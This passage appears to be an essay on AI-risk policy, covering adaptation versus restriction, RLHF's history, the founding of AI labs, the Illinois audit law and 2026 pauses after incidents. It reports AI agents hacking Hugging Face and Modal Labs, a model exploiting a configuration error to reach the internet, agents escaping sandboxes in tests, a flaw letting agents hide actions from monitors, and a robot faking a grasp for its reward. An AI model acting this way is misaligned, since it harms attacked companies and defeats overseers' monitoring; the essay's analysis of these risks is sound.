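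Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations like the hospital's for an AI catastrophe, because forecasters have no past cases or precise model to work from. They want governments to choose policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong, which is much the same as making robust choices. This is sound advice for choosing between policies, but governments must also decide how much to spend on each. A treasury that gives ten times as much to hospitals as to AI inspectors is still making a rough judgement about probabilities.

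They recommend a policy of resilience, which includes "taking actions before harm occurs" to limit the damage when it does. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing models. They think governments could not enforce nonproliferation because too many organisations already know how to build such systems. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience also matters for harms spread thinly across society, and that governments need to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee.

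*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of such measures for several dangers. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which systems exist and who has them. The paper follows a harm through five stages: someone develops an AI system, others gain access to it, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. For example, a criminal may use AI to write convincing emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff, trick one of them into revealing a password, steal weapon designs, and sell them to a hostile government. Restrictions on AI act at the first two stages, and adaptation acts at the other three.

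| Kind of measure | Against AI-made lies in an election | Against AI-aided attacks on power or water supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make harmful use harder or riskier | Make interference a crime | Agree with other countries to bring attackers to justice |
| Defence: stop the use from causing harm | Tools that detect AI-made video and sound | Cyber defences that use AI themselves |
| Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | Rerun the election in extreme cases | Backup equipment and plans for rapid repair |

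Restrictions also become harder to maintain as AI gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Keeping a dangerous ability away from everyone would eventually mean monitoring very many small companies, and perhaps private citizens. A restriction therefore mostly gives society time, which is wasted unless somebody uses it to build defences.

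### Adaptation that has to start early

Almost everything in the table has to be in place before the attack. A water company cannot order spare pumps on the day criminals disable the old ones, and parliament cannot deter interference in an election by passing a law after the vote. Bernardi and colleagues recognise this when they distinguish reactive adaptation, which follows the harm, from proactive adaptation, which anticipates it. Proactive adaptation is a form of preparation, so anyone who opposes early action because society will adapt overlooks much of how societies adapt.

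Reacting can still work well when harm comes in small amounts. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of British pedestrians. Collisions rose as cars spread, then fell, partly because of speed limits, safety campaigns and more careful walkers. But people learned from many separate accidents over decades, and none prevented the country from responding to the next one. A single attack that shut down hospitals nationwide would give the country much less opportunity to learn.

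A government may also wrongly believe it is resilient. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring resilience in advance by defining the outcome that matters, such as coping with a particular shock, and then finding indicators of the capacities that should produce it. Nobody can fully validate such indicators for an AI transition beforehand, but a hospital could at least test how long it can treat patients with its computers switched off.

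Once adaptation includes work done in advance, the two camps recommend many of the same steps. Narayanan and Kapoor want more technical expertise in government, more international cooperation, early warning systems, transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against known dangers. They call these policies "no regret" because the policies should help whatever happens with AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to hire more experts, and suggest higher pay and simpler hiring rules to attract them. They want officials to have good AI tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor want the same for defenders. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong about what AI is, but that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that if AI is more dangerous than they believe, it is even more important not to slow down the defenders.

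The camps disagree about who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and openly published models because they fear that a few companies or governments will gain too much power. They accept that this approach could make a superintelligence harder to control. MacAskill and Moorhouse also fear concentrated power, but they are willing to consider compulsory tests before release and a deliberate slowdown. No set of robust policies settles this disagreement, because publishing a model helps in one future and may be disastrous in another, and nobody can recall the copies.

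Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course. To do that, governments need to know what signs to watch for. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on an event that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may look too small to justify changing policy. Both camps could accept a sign like this, since one expects the event to happen soon and the other expects it not to.

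### A research idea that spread and one that did not

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which addressed a basic problem in controlling AI. Developers usually trained reinforcement learning systems to maximise a score, but nobody can write a formula for most of what people want. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A program learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

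OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained in much the same way, and other companies also adopted the method. Work that began partly from concern about future AI had reached the public within about five years.

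It is less certain how much safer the method made anyone. It teaches a system to produce what people approve of, which may not be what is good for them. In the original experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it had grasped it. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that small teams with access to a model can cheaply remove safeguards that its developers trained into it.

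Some critics think the method did harm because it turned awkward language models into products people would pay for, which sped up the race to build better ones. Christiano replied in January 2023 that he thought the work had been good on balance, because simpler techniques would have made chatbots nearly as useful and companies would increasingly have turned to the method anyway. If he is right, the early researchers also deserve less credit. If others would have found the method by 2020, the early work provided three extra years to discover its faults, which is useful but much less valuable than the method itself.

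The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, started earlier and took a more theoretical approach. In 2014 it published a research agenda on how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. One question was how such a reasoner should treat a mathematical claim it hasn't yet had time to prove or refute. The institute's researchers made real progress on this in 2016. They hoped engineers would need such a theory to build an AI whose behaviour they could rely on.

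The companies instead trained very large neural networks, whose reasoning no one designs step by step, and the theory has had little use in making them safe. At the end of 2020 the institute reported limited progress on newer research it had started in 2017. In January 2024 it said that alignment work had gone too slowly and that it would now focus on persuading governments and the public to stop the development of more powerful AI.

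The contrast fits Ord's warning about choosing specific research too early. Christiano and his colleagues worked with the kind of neural network that developers were already using, so others could apply the method to bigger ones. The institute prepared for a kind of AI that nobody built. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, though. Counting only published theorems would also be unfair, since Yudkowsky's warnings brought many people into the field.

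The evaluation organisation METR was one of the more useful results of early concern. It began as the team that tested AI systems for dangerous abilities at the research centre Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI in 2021. By the time OpenAI needed outsiders to examine its agents in the summer of 2026, METR had years of practice. A company or government that began hiring evaluators that July would have had to train them first.

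### Whether concern made the danger worse

People who were worried about AI also founded some of the companies now racing to build it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others launched OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in advanced AI, had helped DeepMind find funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". If Altman is right, some people who heard Yudkowsky's warnings decided to build such AI themselves.

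Altman may have enjoyed crediting a critic with his company's existence, so his remark isn't proof. But concern about AI safety later helped start another AI company. Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, partly because of disagreements about safety, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's closest rivals.

Amodei defends this choice in a November 2026 essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei says that the risks depend heavily on how people build AI, and that Anthropic aims for a "race to the top", which means "showing by example that responsible practices are possible". As an example, he says that when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says,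 those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead the race to the top, which encourages its rivals in both races. He thinks this is not worth it because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. A company that stayed a little behind would still recruit people and publish its methods but would put less pressure on the leader.

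Defenders of the founders can reply that advanced AI was coming anyway. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers invented the transformer. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading companies might have employed fewer people who worried about safety, though no one can test this. But competition between these companies has clearly brought forward some products, and their timing is part of what frightens people now. Acting on concern can therefore do harm as well as good, and people who join a company, fund a campaign or draft a law because they are worried have to ask which their action is likely to do.

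### An audit law from before the summer

Illinois enacted its law on AI audits days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the incident that dominated the news. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the state's House approved Senate Bill 315 by 110 votes to 0 in late May, a week after the Senate passed it by 52 to 5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

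Most of the Illinois bill's content came from earlier work, since legislators modelled it on the laws that California and New York passed in 2025. California had first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits every year. Its governor vetoed that bill in September 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the fight over it brought sceptics of catastrophic risk together as an organised camp. The early attempt therefore had a political drawback, but it also produced a draft, a public debate and, a year later, a lighter Californian law. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but both it and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill.

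Illinois now has the first American law to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) explains. The law applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, have outsiders check that they follow it, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. Much of what the law requires is on Narayanan and Kapoor's list of steps that should help however AI develops. It passed almost unanimously, which suggests they were right to expect broad agreement on those steps.

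The audits were the disputed part of the bill. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make very subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, answered that legislators had checked whether anyone could do the work and had found both small specialist firms and large accounting companies. The law was practical partly because others had already started to build an auditing industry.

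The legislators were responding partly to forecasts and partly to recent harm, though not to the events of that summer. At the signing, Didech spoke of a mass shooting inspired by AI and an AI-assisted attack on a city's water utility, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). He also mentioned Mythos, a model that Anthropic had called too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public.

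The audits may still come too late. During the debate, legislators moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, so the audits start eighteen months after the governor signed. The transition has about a 6.5% chance of arriving in that time at the yearly rate implied by Ord's forecast, and a little over a 50% chance at the rate from Lifland and colleagues' newest forecast.

### The letter and the pauses

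On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face and had hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. A week later 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Simon Willison later wrote on his weblog that the statement had 1,324 signatories.

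The breach clearly affected how people received the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said society might need time to "harden" against new abilities. But the breach did not necessarily cause the letter just because it came a week earlier. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted tools for slowing down if it ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. They were asking to prepare without knowing whether a slowdown would be needed, and people who had never thought about the subject before July would have been unlikely to ask for that.

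The letter also showed that years of concern had produced many people willing to sign but hardly any mechanisms a government could use. Lifland and several co-authors had recently published a plan for an international slowdown, but when the letter came out they had no comparable plan for the United States alone. They spent most of a week thinking of options and published them as *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), warning that none was as well thought through as the international plan. In November, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" meant or how to enforce it. He expects governments to try it sooner or later, and thinks policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless people work out the mechanisms now.

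OpenAI's pauses came much more directly from the incidents. In August it announced that it had stopped one kind of training on models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, while OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. In *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, PYMNTS quotes the company's explanation that the risks of testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again, this time for its most capable models.

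OpenAI used the second pause to let teams of agents try to break out. The agents found unknown flaws in widely used software and escaped their sandboxes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI repaired what they found and resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after it stopped. This is good evidence for adapting as problems appear, because a company can stop a training run quickly, and OpenAI's engineers learned things from the incidents they had not learned beforehand.

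Yet one of the repairs, for a flaw in the data compression tool Brotli, had been in the source code since February, but nobody had released a new version because nobody knew that the flaw endangered anyone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Only organisations with experience and access could have found such weaknesses, and both groups had existed for years before the incidents.

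Anthropic gives a different account of its own delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports on a 30 November essay in which Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. If that is right, this is the clearest case in 2026 of a company slowing down because of a harm it had not yet suffered.

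Outsiders have to take much of that on trust. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that no outsider saw the original date or can check when training begins. Anthropic had also told investors in October, before it sold shares to the public, about a delay of more than a month. The blogger believes the schedule did change, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but doubts that the delay hurt the company much. The events of the summer may also have influenced Anthropic, because a company can learn from a rival's accident.

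Anthropic's six-week delay probably does little to postpone dangerous abilities, because the company's other research continues, so most progress does too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones them by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The better test of the delay is whether Anthropic's security and alignment are stronger in January than they would have been without it.

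Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait on its own. Lifland expects that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. All these estimates come from an uncertain model with a wide range of results. Lifland could publish them the day after Amodei's essay because his team had been working on pacing for months, whereas in August it had only a week's worth of ideas to offer.
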